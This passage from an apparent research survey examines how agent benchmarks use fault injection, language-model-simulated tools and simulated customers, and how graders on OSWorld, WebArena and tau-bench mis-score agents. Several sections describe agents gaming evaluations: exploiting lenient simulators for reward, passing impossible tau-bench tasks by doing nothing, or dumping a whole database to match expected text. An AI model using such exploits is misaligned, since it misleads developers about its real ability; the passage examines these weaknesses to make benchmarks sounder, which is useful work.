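The alternative is to make some calls fail deliberately, which is called fault injection. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides 6,800 tasks with simulated databases, search tools, files and calendars. Each task has a fault plan that specifies which call will fail and how. The faults are schema changes, rate limits, timeouts, authorization failures and misleading error messages. The plan is the same on every run, so a developer who changes an agent can attribute a better score to that change, which is difficult on MCP-Atlas.

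Sigdel and Baral's first tests of the benchmark used three rule-based programs and no language models. Each program completed 25% of the tasks. They succeeded on about half of those with timeouts or changed schemas and on none of those with rate limits or authorization failures. Because no program completed a task with either of the last two problems, it is unclear whether the programs were too simple or those tasks were impossible. *Bench2Robust* avoids this ambiguity by separating episodes where the original route still works from those where every route is blocked and the agent should ask for help.

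Other studies have injected faults into tasks for language models and measured the effect:

| Study | Injected fault | Score without fault | Score with fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Injector*, two open models | Mix based on bug reports | 8.08 out of 10 | 3.23 out of 10 |
| *AgentNoiseBench*, GPT-5.2 | Misleading or incomplete tool output, and failed calls | 81% | 61% |
| Kraishan, six models | One tool disappears | 63.3% | 39.9% |
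| Kraishan, six models | One timeout | 63.3% | 59.6% |
| Kraishan, six models | One corrupted value | 63.3% | 60.4% |

The rows use different measures, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Kraishan's percentages are the share of runs that ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the small drops for a timeout and a corrupted value could be due to chance. A corrupted value can also lead an agent to give the user a wrong answer without changing the final state.

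### Do the injected faults match real ones?

The *MCP-Injector* figures come from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), which tried to copy real faults. The study used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects, then injected faults in the proportions it found. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying didn't help.

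But bug reports are a biased sample. People are more likely to report faults that persist than a rate limit that clears after a minute or a dropped filter they never noticed. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias and describe their mix of faults as a stress test. The mix also leaves out changed schemas, shortened results and missing records. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that about 88% of the faults it labelled concerned configuration or server settings. An agent might see many of these only as an error message or a tool that never starts.

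*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its fault categories on records of real interactions, but a language model wrote the faults. The researchers tuned that model's instructions to lower another model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so GPT-5.2's 20-point drop is closer to a bad case than a typical one. Li and colleagues point out that the categories also don't include dropped filters.

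Even less is known about how often live services fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses hand-picked fault rates of 5% to 30% of calls. In the *MCP-Injector* experiment, about 88% of runs encountered at least one fault, so the drop in scores is weak evidence of how agents would perform with a service that rarely fails.

The true fault rate is difficult to measure because doing so can overload someone else's service. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) probed ten live servers gently, so it left out rate limits, timeouts and partly completed actions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 internet-facing MCP servers were unreachable about three days later, but many were temporary installations that no business would rely on. A company that already uses an agent could count the faults in its own logs and inject them at that rate, but it would miss silent failures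 unless it also ran something like the differential probe.

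## What goes wrong when a language model plays the tool?

A developer who writes a mock tool by hand has to program every reply in advance. When a language model plays the tool, it writes each reply on the spot, so a reply can have the right format and still contradict an earlier one or report something the real service would never return.

### How one simulator works

*PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, used to train agents to plan long sequences of tool calls. None of the calls reaches a real service. When the agent makes a call, the software sends a prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The prompt contains the user's request, the recent calls and replies, the tool's description, and the arguments (the values the agent has filled in). It instructs the model to write only what the tool would return, such as a few lines of data or a status message. The same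 model decides whether the calls so far have completed the user's request. If they have, it adds a marker that ends the episode, and the software strips the marker from the reply.

The software saves each reply and reuses it if the same request comes up in the same context. If the model is unavailable, the software can pick a reply from a prepared pool or fill in a template.

In training, the agent gains half a point when the simulator's reply looks like a valid result and loses half a point when it contains an error. It also earns points for choosing the same tool as a reference solution and for finishing the task. If the simulator is lenient, the agent can therefore earn points for a call that the real service would have rejected, and agents may learn to exploit this (see "How do agents exploit the quirks of a simulated environment?").

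Li, Cai and colleagues also test their agents on simulated tools. GPT-4o judges whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the agent's calls and the final outputs. By this measure, their agent based on Qwen2.5-7B completed 20.34% of tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark designed to run real applications. The figure isn't comparable with scores from Toolathlon's own software, because one model wrote the outputs and another judged success from them.

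### From testing agents to training them

Early model-played tools were mainly for testing. ToolEmu (2024) used a language model as a sandbox so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without giving an agent real tools. StableToolBench (2024) used one to make a benchmark that relies on public services repeatable. Its successor, MirrorAPI, trained the simulating model on recorded requests and responses. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises StableToolBench for answering invalid requests that a real server would reject, and for treating each call separately from the ones before it.

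Much of the newer work is about training, which can take millions of tool calls. Developers now use small models trained to play tools, simulators that record what has changed, and programs that a language model writes once and that then run as ordinary code.

### One episode with four kinds of error

The example below is invented. The user has asked for a ten-person room with a projector at 2 pm on Friday and wants the design team invited.

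| Step | Agent's call | Simulated reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_rooms(day="Friday") | Cedar: 10 seats, projector, free at 2 pm | The agent searched only by day, but the reply lists just the room that suits the user |
| 2 | book_room(room="Cedar", day="Friday", time="14:00") | Confirmed, booking 4471 | None |
| 3 | send_invitation(to="design team") | Invitation sent | The tool requires an email address |
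| 4 | get_room(room="Cedar") | 10 seats | None |
| 5 | list_bookings(day="Friday") | No bookings | The booking from step 2 is missing |
| 6 | get_room(room="Cedar") | 8 seats | The same call returned 10 seats in step 4 |

The replies in steps 1 and 3 make the agent look better than it is. The replies in steps 5 and 6 could make it look worse, because a careful agent that checks its booking might then book a second room.

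The error in step 1 can happen because the simulator receives the user's request along with the call. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also give the simulator the user's underlying goal, which a real booking system would not have and which the agent has to work out from the conversation. They argue that this extra information is what allows a model with 8 billion parameters to train another copy of itself. When they withheld the goal from the simulated tools, user and grader together, the trained agent's score on multi-turn tool-calling tasks fell from 46.4% to 43.0%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that drop came from the tools.

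*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript with a milder example. An agent making a family newsletter sends a transcription tool the address of an audio file on example.com, a domain reserved for examples. The tool returns a passage about planting marigolds, with a confidence score of 0.96. There was no recording, so the simulator must have made up the text from the file name and whatever context it had. That is reasonable if the file is supposed to exist in the scenario. But an agent trained this way may never encounter a broken link, or a recording that turns out to be about something else.

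Records can go missing, as in step 5, when the simulator's history is limited. Li, Cai and colleagues give the simulator only the recent calls, so in a long episode an early booking may no longer be in the prompt. Step 6 can happen without any special cause, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Reusing earlier replies

Contradictory replies are particularly harmful in training. Lyu and colleagues have an agent attempt each task 16 times, and the training method reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose the agent makes identical calls in two attempts, but the simulator returns Cedar as free in one and taken in the other. Training could then make the same call more likely because of the first attempt and less likely because of the second.

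To fix this, they keep a list of calls and replies for each task. When a new call arrives, the simulating model looks for an equivalent one in the list and repeats its reply. It can match calls that differ only in wording. If the list has no equivalent call, the model writes a new reply and adds it to the list. The lists average about 30 entries, short enough to fit in the prompt.

This would fix the number of seats in step 6, but it could cause errors with anything the agent can change. The list matches calls only by tool and arguments, so list_bookings could return the same reply before and after step 2, when the reply should change. All 16 attempts also share the list, so a booking from one attempt could appear in another, like the reset leaks in "When do mock tools misreport what happened?" Li, Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the recent history to match as well. But the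 history grows between steps 4 and 6, so step 6 no longer counts as a repeat of step 4, and the simulator could contradict itself.

Lyu and colleagues say that the list makes training much more stable, but they report no training run without it. They also replaced the 30-billion-parameter simulating model with a 235-billion-parameter one, and the trained agent did no better. They conclude that simulating a tool mostly requires formatting and matching. Another possible explanation is that their training and tests gave little advantage to an agent that had practised with more realistic replies.

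### Keeping a record of the state

Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task in simulation before it uses the real tools. The software first checks each call against the schema for missing inputs, wrong data types and values outside the permitted list. A helper model then checks for mistakes that only the prose description reveals, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool requires the stock symbol "AAPL". In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the schema checks caught every schema error and accepted every correct call. The helper models caught 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, so about a third reached a simulator that would write a plausible reply.

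Catching the rest wouldn't necessarily make Gecko more realistic, because a live service may ignore such a mistake, as the people-search service did.

In Gecko, a model updates a short written summary of the state after each valid call. If the summary lists three apples in the cart and the agent removes one, the updated summary should list two. The simulator reads the summary before writing its next reply, so a booking made in step 2 should still exist in step 5. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, removing the summary lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 72% to 68%. But the model can miss an update, and one missed update can affect every later reply. Gecko limits these errors by running the real tools at the end of each turn, which isn't possible when the whole environment is simulated.

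A summary also can't include data that the simulator never had. In tau2-bench's airline tasks, the flights and reservations are in a database hidden from the agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore let read-only tools query the benchmark's database, and simulated only the tools that change something. The flight times are then correct, but a booking that exists only in the simulation won't appear when the agent reads the database, unless the software combines the simulated changes with the database's records.

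### Training a model to play tools

*GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters as a general tool simulator. Its training data cover more than 20,000 tools, but a language model wrote the example calls, replies and error messages, so GTM learned to imitate another model's version of how tools respond. MirrorAPI's recorded responses avoid that problem, but they can't show how a service handles requests that nobody made or how it behaves after an update.

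Ren and colleagues trained agents with GTM and tested them on real tools. On web search, the agent scored 0.417, compared with 0.424 for one trained on a real search service, and each training step was about six times faster with GTM. Training with GTM worked much less well for a retrieval tool, a type they had kept out of GTM's training data. The agent's score reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, while an agent trained on the real tool kept improving to about 0.40. An agent trained with GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the other 70 reached a final score of 0.41.

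In both experiments, the researchers gave GTM the correct answers to the agent's questions so that it could write suitable replies. The good result on search therefore applies to a simulator that has the correct answers, which wouldn't be available for a task with no known answer.

They also trained a specialised version on real results to predict whether code for a graphics processor will compile, whether it will run correctly, and how fast. Its predictions of correctness were 96% accurate, but calling every program broken would have been 88% accurate, because the reported figures imply that only 298 of about 2,460 test programs worked. The simulator recognised 71% of the working programs, so an agent training with it would see nearly three in ten of its working programs marked as failures.

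Many of the tools that agents use at work are harder to imitate. Ren and colleagues compared GTM's training tools with more than 39,000 tools from an online marketplace and found an overlap of just over 20%. Most connections to services such as Slack, Discord and GitHub were outside that overlap. The researchers consider these hard to simulate without access to the systems behind them.

### Replacing the model with code

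AutoForge, EnvScaler and AWM use a language model to write the tools as code, together with a database, before the episode starts. The computer then runs that code during the episode, so no language model plays the tools. In the room-booking example, book_room and list_bookings would use the same table, so the booking would still be there in step 5. The number of seats wouldn't change either, and the search in step 1 would return every matching room because the code never receives the user's request. Step 3 would still depend on whether the code checks for an email address.

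Generated code can have the same defects as hand-written mocks, such as a tool that reports success without storing anything. It makes the simulator consistent, but the simulator may still behave differently from the real service because the code may be based on a wrong guess about how that service works.

Tang and colleagues object that this approach needs expensive proprietary models, and that the finished environments can't become harder as the agent improves. In their comparison, training Qwen3-8B took 30 hours with model-played tools and 170 with EnvScaler. The agent trained on model-played tools beat those trained with EnvScaler and AWM on five of six test sets. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, EnvScaler won four of the six. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 26% against 24% on the 50 airline tasks, which is a difference of one task. The results suggest both approaches can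 work for training, but don't show which simulator is closer to real software.

### How close are the replies to real ones?

Few of the published figures compare a simulated reply with a real one:

| Simulator | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, general tools | 89.4% of replies passed all checks, averaged over three settings | Another model's judgement |
| Ren and colleagues, graphics code | 90.65% of predictions about compiling were correct | Results of compiling the code |
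| Tang and colleagues | Tool replies scored 3.77 out of 5 | Another model's judgement |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model grader recognised 91.3% of successful runs, against 96.7% with the benchmark's own tools | The benchmark's official grades |

Only the graphics-code figure directly compares a simulator's outputs with the real tool's. Gecko's figure is indirect because it measures whether a grader can still identify success. The "real" tools in that test were also the benchmark's own programs, not live services. A model judge can detect a contradiction or a missing field, but without access to the real data it can score an invented flight as highly as a real one.

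Tang and colleagues argue that training doesn't need perfect replies. An agent learning to use a weather tool has to choose the tool, enter the right city and date, and read the result correctly, and it can practise all of this even if the reported temperature is wrong. *ClawEnvKit* defends mock tools in a similar way. Both arguments are convincing for simple calls but weaker for recovery from errors. Neither applies to benchmarks, where an unrealistic reply can change the score.

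### A benchmark with 281 model-played tools

Evaluations still use language models to play tools. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 customer-support scenarios, with a language model playing 281 tools from the production catalogue of Dialpad, a business communications company. The researchers, who work at Dialpad, avoided the live tools partly because these often lack separate test environments.

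Their simulator combines several of the fixes described above. The prompt contains the tool's schema, the simulated customer's account details, the conversation so far and any planned failure. It also includes instructions to check the arguments, return an error for an invalid call, and keep hidden notes about the scenario out of the reply. The software also stores earlier replies.

GPT-5.4 came first, passing 45.0% of scenarios on average across five model judges. Their pass rates for it ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%, but all five put it first, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge. Their agreement isn't evidence that the tools were realistic, because every judge read the same transcripts. If a simulated tool lost a customer's record, the agent could fail through no fault of its own, and all five judges might mark it down.

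The selection of scenarios may have removed some of these cases. Laskar and colleagues started with 1,800 candidates and chose 500 in which GPT-5.5 had produced a successful conversation. This helps to exclude impossible tasks, but it also favours scenarios where the simulated tools worked well with GPT-5.5. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that the tools remain simulations, but don't report how often the replies match production. Dialpad could measure this, since it has records of what the real tools returned (see "How can a simulator be checked against the real service?").

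## Are simulated users easier to serve than real ones?

In some tasks, the user can't give the agent all the information it needs at the start. A customer returning an air purifier may not remember the order number, so the agent has to ask questions to find the order. It also has to get approval before it refunds anything. Testing an agent on tasks like this requires somebody to play the customer.

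In tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, a language model plays the customer. It receives a description of what the customer wants and knows, and writes the customer's messages until it ends the conversation. The agent follows a written policy as it looks up and changes records in a simulated database. The grader passes the episode if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has told the customer any required facts.

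An agent's score can depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and varied only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tests with human customers are needed to tell which rate is more realistic.

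### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Each participant read a task's instructions and chatted with the agent, GPT-5.2. The tools and the grader stayed the same. Each of three separate groups covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four trained specifically to imitate people.

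GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Its completion rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. Only the customer changed, so the difference of up to 14.2 points comes from the simulated user.

All four specialised models gave rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism. A simulated user that role-plays badly can therefore make an agent look worse.

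### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores, each out of 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6

The table shows the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, and the scores that the groups of people got when compared with each other.

| Component | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
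|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | Length, politeness and other features of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| D2, information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| D3, clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| D4, error reaction | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration, from ECE | The agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
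| Evaluation, from MAE | Survey ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across five levels of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the model's survey answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

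Each of the first four components averages several measures of behaviour. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite phrase such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Its politeness score is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. It scored only 6.7 for short messages, because 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Averaging these two scores with those for six other measures gives GPT-4o 31.5 for communication style.

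The index is a poor measure of how much a simulator distorts an agent's score. About two-thirds of the difference between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from communication style and survey ratings, and only about 4% from outcome calibration. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people, but its index was only 61.9. Because ECE ignores the direction of a difference, the index also can't show whether a simulator raises or lowers an agent's score.

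### What makes a simulated customer easy to serve?

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and the agent failed to find the account. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same two facts in a full sentence, and the agent found the order immediately. The person needed eight messages to finish, while GPT-4o needed three. Zhou and colleagues call simulated customers like this one an "easy mode" for agents.

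Cooperative customers are easier to serve because they answer each question fully and politely, so the agent rarely has to interpret a fragment or ask again. Simulated customers also tend to give their details early, which leaves the agent fewer chances to guess wrong. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini, playing the customer, put 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

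Simulated customers also react differently when the agent makes a mistake. People were more accusatory than any of the models playing customers. When an agent opened the wrong booking, one participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", which gave the agent little help. GPT-4o more often suggested something else to try, changing its request in 19.1% of messages compared with 8.4% for people. This can help a stuck agent. But if the customer doesn't object to a mistake, it may stay in the database, which would lower the agent's score.

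These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't vary one behaviour at a time. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models, gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent did worse with it than with people. The study also measured reactions to errors over the whole conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. *ConvApparel*, by Meshi, Balog and colleagues, collected conversations with both good and deliberately bad shopping assistants, which allows a more direct test of how users react to poor service.

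A simulated user can also be harder to serve than a person. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulator completed 92.8% of workflows when the assistant restated what it had just tried, but 62.8% when it reported only success or failure. In one failed run, the simulated user was supposed to ask for up to five car models in turn, but stopped after three. An agent that gives short answers could lose points because the simulated user has a poor memory.

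### Satisfaction ratings and the automatic grade

After each conversation, participants rated the agent in a survey. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored the agent higher than participants did on how human it seemed, by 1.11 points on a scale with a range of 2. It also gave higher scores for the agent overall, by 18% of the scale, and for willingness to use the agent again. Its scores for whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower. A developer relying on simulated ratings would therefore overestimate how much customers like the agent.

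The automatic grade was only weakly related to participants' judgements. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grade leaves out much of what users care about.

That is probably right, but the disagreement doesn't show that the grader was wrong. A customer can't see the database, and may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. An agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request. The grader passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said that a policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly. Some disagreement may also come from tau-bench's known faulty tasks (see "Do cloned websites and virtual desktops overstate or understate ability?").

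### Do more capable models make better simulated users?

In the GPT family, more capable models generally scored higher on the index, but other families showed no reliable improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

Training a model to simulate users can matter more than its general ability. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator with 9 billion parameters that scored 94.0 on a separate test of fidelity to real users, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. But such training doesn't always work, as the four specialised models' poor results on tau-bench show, and a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that agents will succeed as often with the simulator as with real people.

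### Do paid participants behave like real customers?

The participants in tau-bench were also playing a role. A real customer knows what they want, but a participant may misread the instructions or forget part of them. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. If role-playing caused some of these mistakes, the agent would do better with real customers than the human studies suggest, and the gap between simulated and real users would be smaller.

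Other parts of the design could hide some of the gap. Participants with no money at stake have less reason to get angry about a refund. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out careless participants, which may have removed some realistically difficult customers. It isn't clear which effects are larger.

The results also come from two kinds of customer service and participants in one country. The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and the simulators' ranking changed little. But no people talked to that agent, so the effect of simulated customers on its score is unknown.

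### A second study with human customers

Seshadri and colleagues ran their own human study on 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, which makes the average simulated score 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent scored 45.2%, only about 5 points lower.

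Larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the first difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but this doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

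The gap also depends on who the users are. The agent scored 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% is within 1 point of the first group's score but more than 10 points above the second's. Even for the first group, the simulated and human scores differed by an average of 11.7 points when tasks were grouped by difficulty.

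### Can more realistic personas close the gap?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulated customer more difficult by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) used the recorded human conversations to find better instructions for simulated customers. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, and the software kept versions whose conversations resembled the human ones. Judges who read the conversations thought 80.4% of these simulated customers were human, compared with 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of tau2-bench's usual simulated customers.

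Simulated users that sounded human didn't make the agent's scores more accurate, however. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations to test whether simulated users lead to the same outcomes as real ones. The agent's success rate with human users was 61%. It differed from that by 9 points when GPT-5.4 Mini played an ordinary simulated customer, and by 22 points with the personas from Chopra and colleagues' method. Kantharuban and Mueller had to adapt that method to their own test software, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Their alternative, which learns persona instructions from recorded conversations, reduced the error from 21 points to 12 for one model, made little difference for another, and increased the error for a third.

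The index can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring a particular agent. The score on the behavioural part of the index didn't reliably drop for any of them. Three other sets of measures each caught five or six, and the paper's own set caught all ten. The comparison puts the index at a disadvantage, because the tasks involved building apps and documents, and a set was counted as catching a fault if just one of its measures dropped. Even so, the missed faults matter, because a simulator that approves broken work would mislead anyone comparing agents.

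Another way to judge a simulator is to test whether agents trained with it do better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model simply told to act as a user made no clear difference, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. Training with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58%.

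These were open-ended chats without tools. For customer service, Chopra and colleagues trained one agent with ordinary simulated customers and another with their personas added, then tested both in 239 chats with people. The success rate was 29.5% for the first agent and 36.4% for the second. With so few chats, the difference could be due to chance.

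## Do cloned websites and virtual desktops overstate or understate ability?

Cloned websites and virtual desktops can do either, sometimes on the same benchmark. A score is too low if the grader rejects correct work or a task is impossible. It is too high if the grader accepts work the agent didn't do, or if a clone leaves out an obstacle that would have stopped the agent on the live site. Researchers can find grading errors by comparing recorded runs with the official verdicts, but the effect of a missing obstacle is harder to measure because that requires a comparable run on the live site.

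### Correct work that graders reject

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures:

| Benchmark | Setting | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Virtual desktop | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Cloned websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
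| VisualWebArena | Cloned websites, tasks with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow, a business platform | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

The agent wasn't at fault in 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%). In one WebArena run, the agent had to find the posts that recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly, but the grader's text comparison rejected the answer. One OSWorld task requires the agent to report the battery percentage, which is impossible because the virtual machine has no battery.

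The broken tasks in AssistantBench are harder to classify. In one, an agent searching for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. Dong and colleagues blame the environment, which is fair if the aim is to measure the agent's skill. But someone using the agent on the live web will run into the same CAPTCHA, and the search will still fail.

These percentages are shares of failures, not of all tasks. Suppose an agent scores 60% on OSWorld, failing 40 of every 100 tasks. If 8 of every 57 failures are really correct solutions, the grader has wrongly rejected between 5 and 6 of the 40, and the agent's score should be about 66%. For an agent that scores 86%, the same rate adds only 2 points. But the rate may change as agents improve, because impossible tasks remain failures however good the agent is, and so make up a larger share of the failures.

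The figures for single benchmarks are rough. With 5 wrong verdicts in 23 runs, the 95% confidence interval for WebArena extends from about 10% to 42%, and even WorkArena's rate could be as high as 14%. It was also difficult to judge whether a verdict was wrong. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The share of wrong verdicts among the 104 ranged from 7.7% by one model's count to 20.2% by one group's.

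The 57 OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, so these errors remained after an earlier round of corrections. Without screenshots, one model identified 8 cases where correct work was rejected, compared with 14 when it had them. The other identified 6, compared with 10.

### Tasks that break when websites change

Some of OSWorld's browser tasks use live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Many of the graders check for a particular element in a page's code, and a redesign can remove or rename it.

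Zhu and colleagues report that broken tasks lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in the Chrome section. That is the largest effect they could have, since 13 of the section's 46 tasks (28%) were broken. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 would lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

Network problems can also cause eight OSWorld tasks that use Google Drive to fail before the agent starts. The OSWorld team says on its website that developers may leave these tasks out, so two published scores may cover slightly different sets of tasks.

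### A human review of WebArena-Lite

Reviewing a sample of failures doesn't show how far an agent's overall score is off. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed every failed run of GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks. They tested the agent with a limit of 15 or 25 actions, and with or without written guidance on how to do similar tasks:

| Action limit | Written guidance | Official score | Score after review |
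|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| 15 | Yes | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| 25 | No | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| 25 | Yes | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The official scores were 5.5 to 8.5 points too low. Reviewers changed a verdict only when records or screenshots showed that the agent had met the request, and they didn't accept the agent's own notes as proof. Common causes of wrong verdicts were correct answers in the wrong format and site changes that the grader's final check missed. Between 8% and 11% of the failure verdicts were wrong, a lower share than Dong and colleagues found for WebArena but roughly consistent with their wide interval.

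The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. Without guidance, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks with a limit of 25 actions than with a limit of 15. After the review, the difference was one task. A developer who relied on the official scores might have concluded that allowing more actions hurt performance.

Because Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, their corrections could only raise a score. WebArena also passes some work that it shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues found that one of its text checks looks only for the correct answer, so a reply can pass even if it also contains irrelevant information. For some tasks where the correct answer is "N/A", the model used as a grader accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. This estimate shouldn't be subtracted from Gan and colleagues' correction, because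 the two studies used different agents and sets of tasks.

### How an agent can pass by doing nothing

The customer-service benchmark tau-bench is an extreme example. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow the customer to change. The agent should refuse, so the grader passes it if the database is unchanged. An agent that never looks up the ticket, reads the rules or answers the customer therefore passes too.

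These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that only returns empty responses scores 38% on the full airline set, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%.

Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 (38%) are impossible, and the grader passes an agent on these whether it correctly refuses or does nothing. An agent that scores 50% has passed 25 tasks, and if those include all 19 impossible ones, it has completed only 6 of the 31 possible ones. This doesn't mean that published airline scores are 38 points too high, because an agent that reads the rules and refuses deserves to pass.

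In another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database. An agent could pass these by printing the whole database, a type of exploit covered in "How do agents exploit the quirks of a simulated environment?"

These figures are for the original tau-bench in 2025 and may not apply to its successor, tau2-bench, but a developer could easily repeat the test by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues recommend baseline comparisons in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they propose for catching such faults before release. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged success and seven had flaws in their tasks.

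Some newer benchmarks are checked for scoring errors in both directions. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people completed each task, and several leading models then attempted it. The developers inspected these runs for correct solutions that lost points and shortcuts that earned them. In one example they give, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but an agent can get credit for a driving route if the grader checks only the places along the way.

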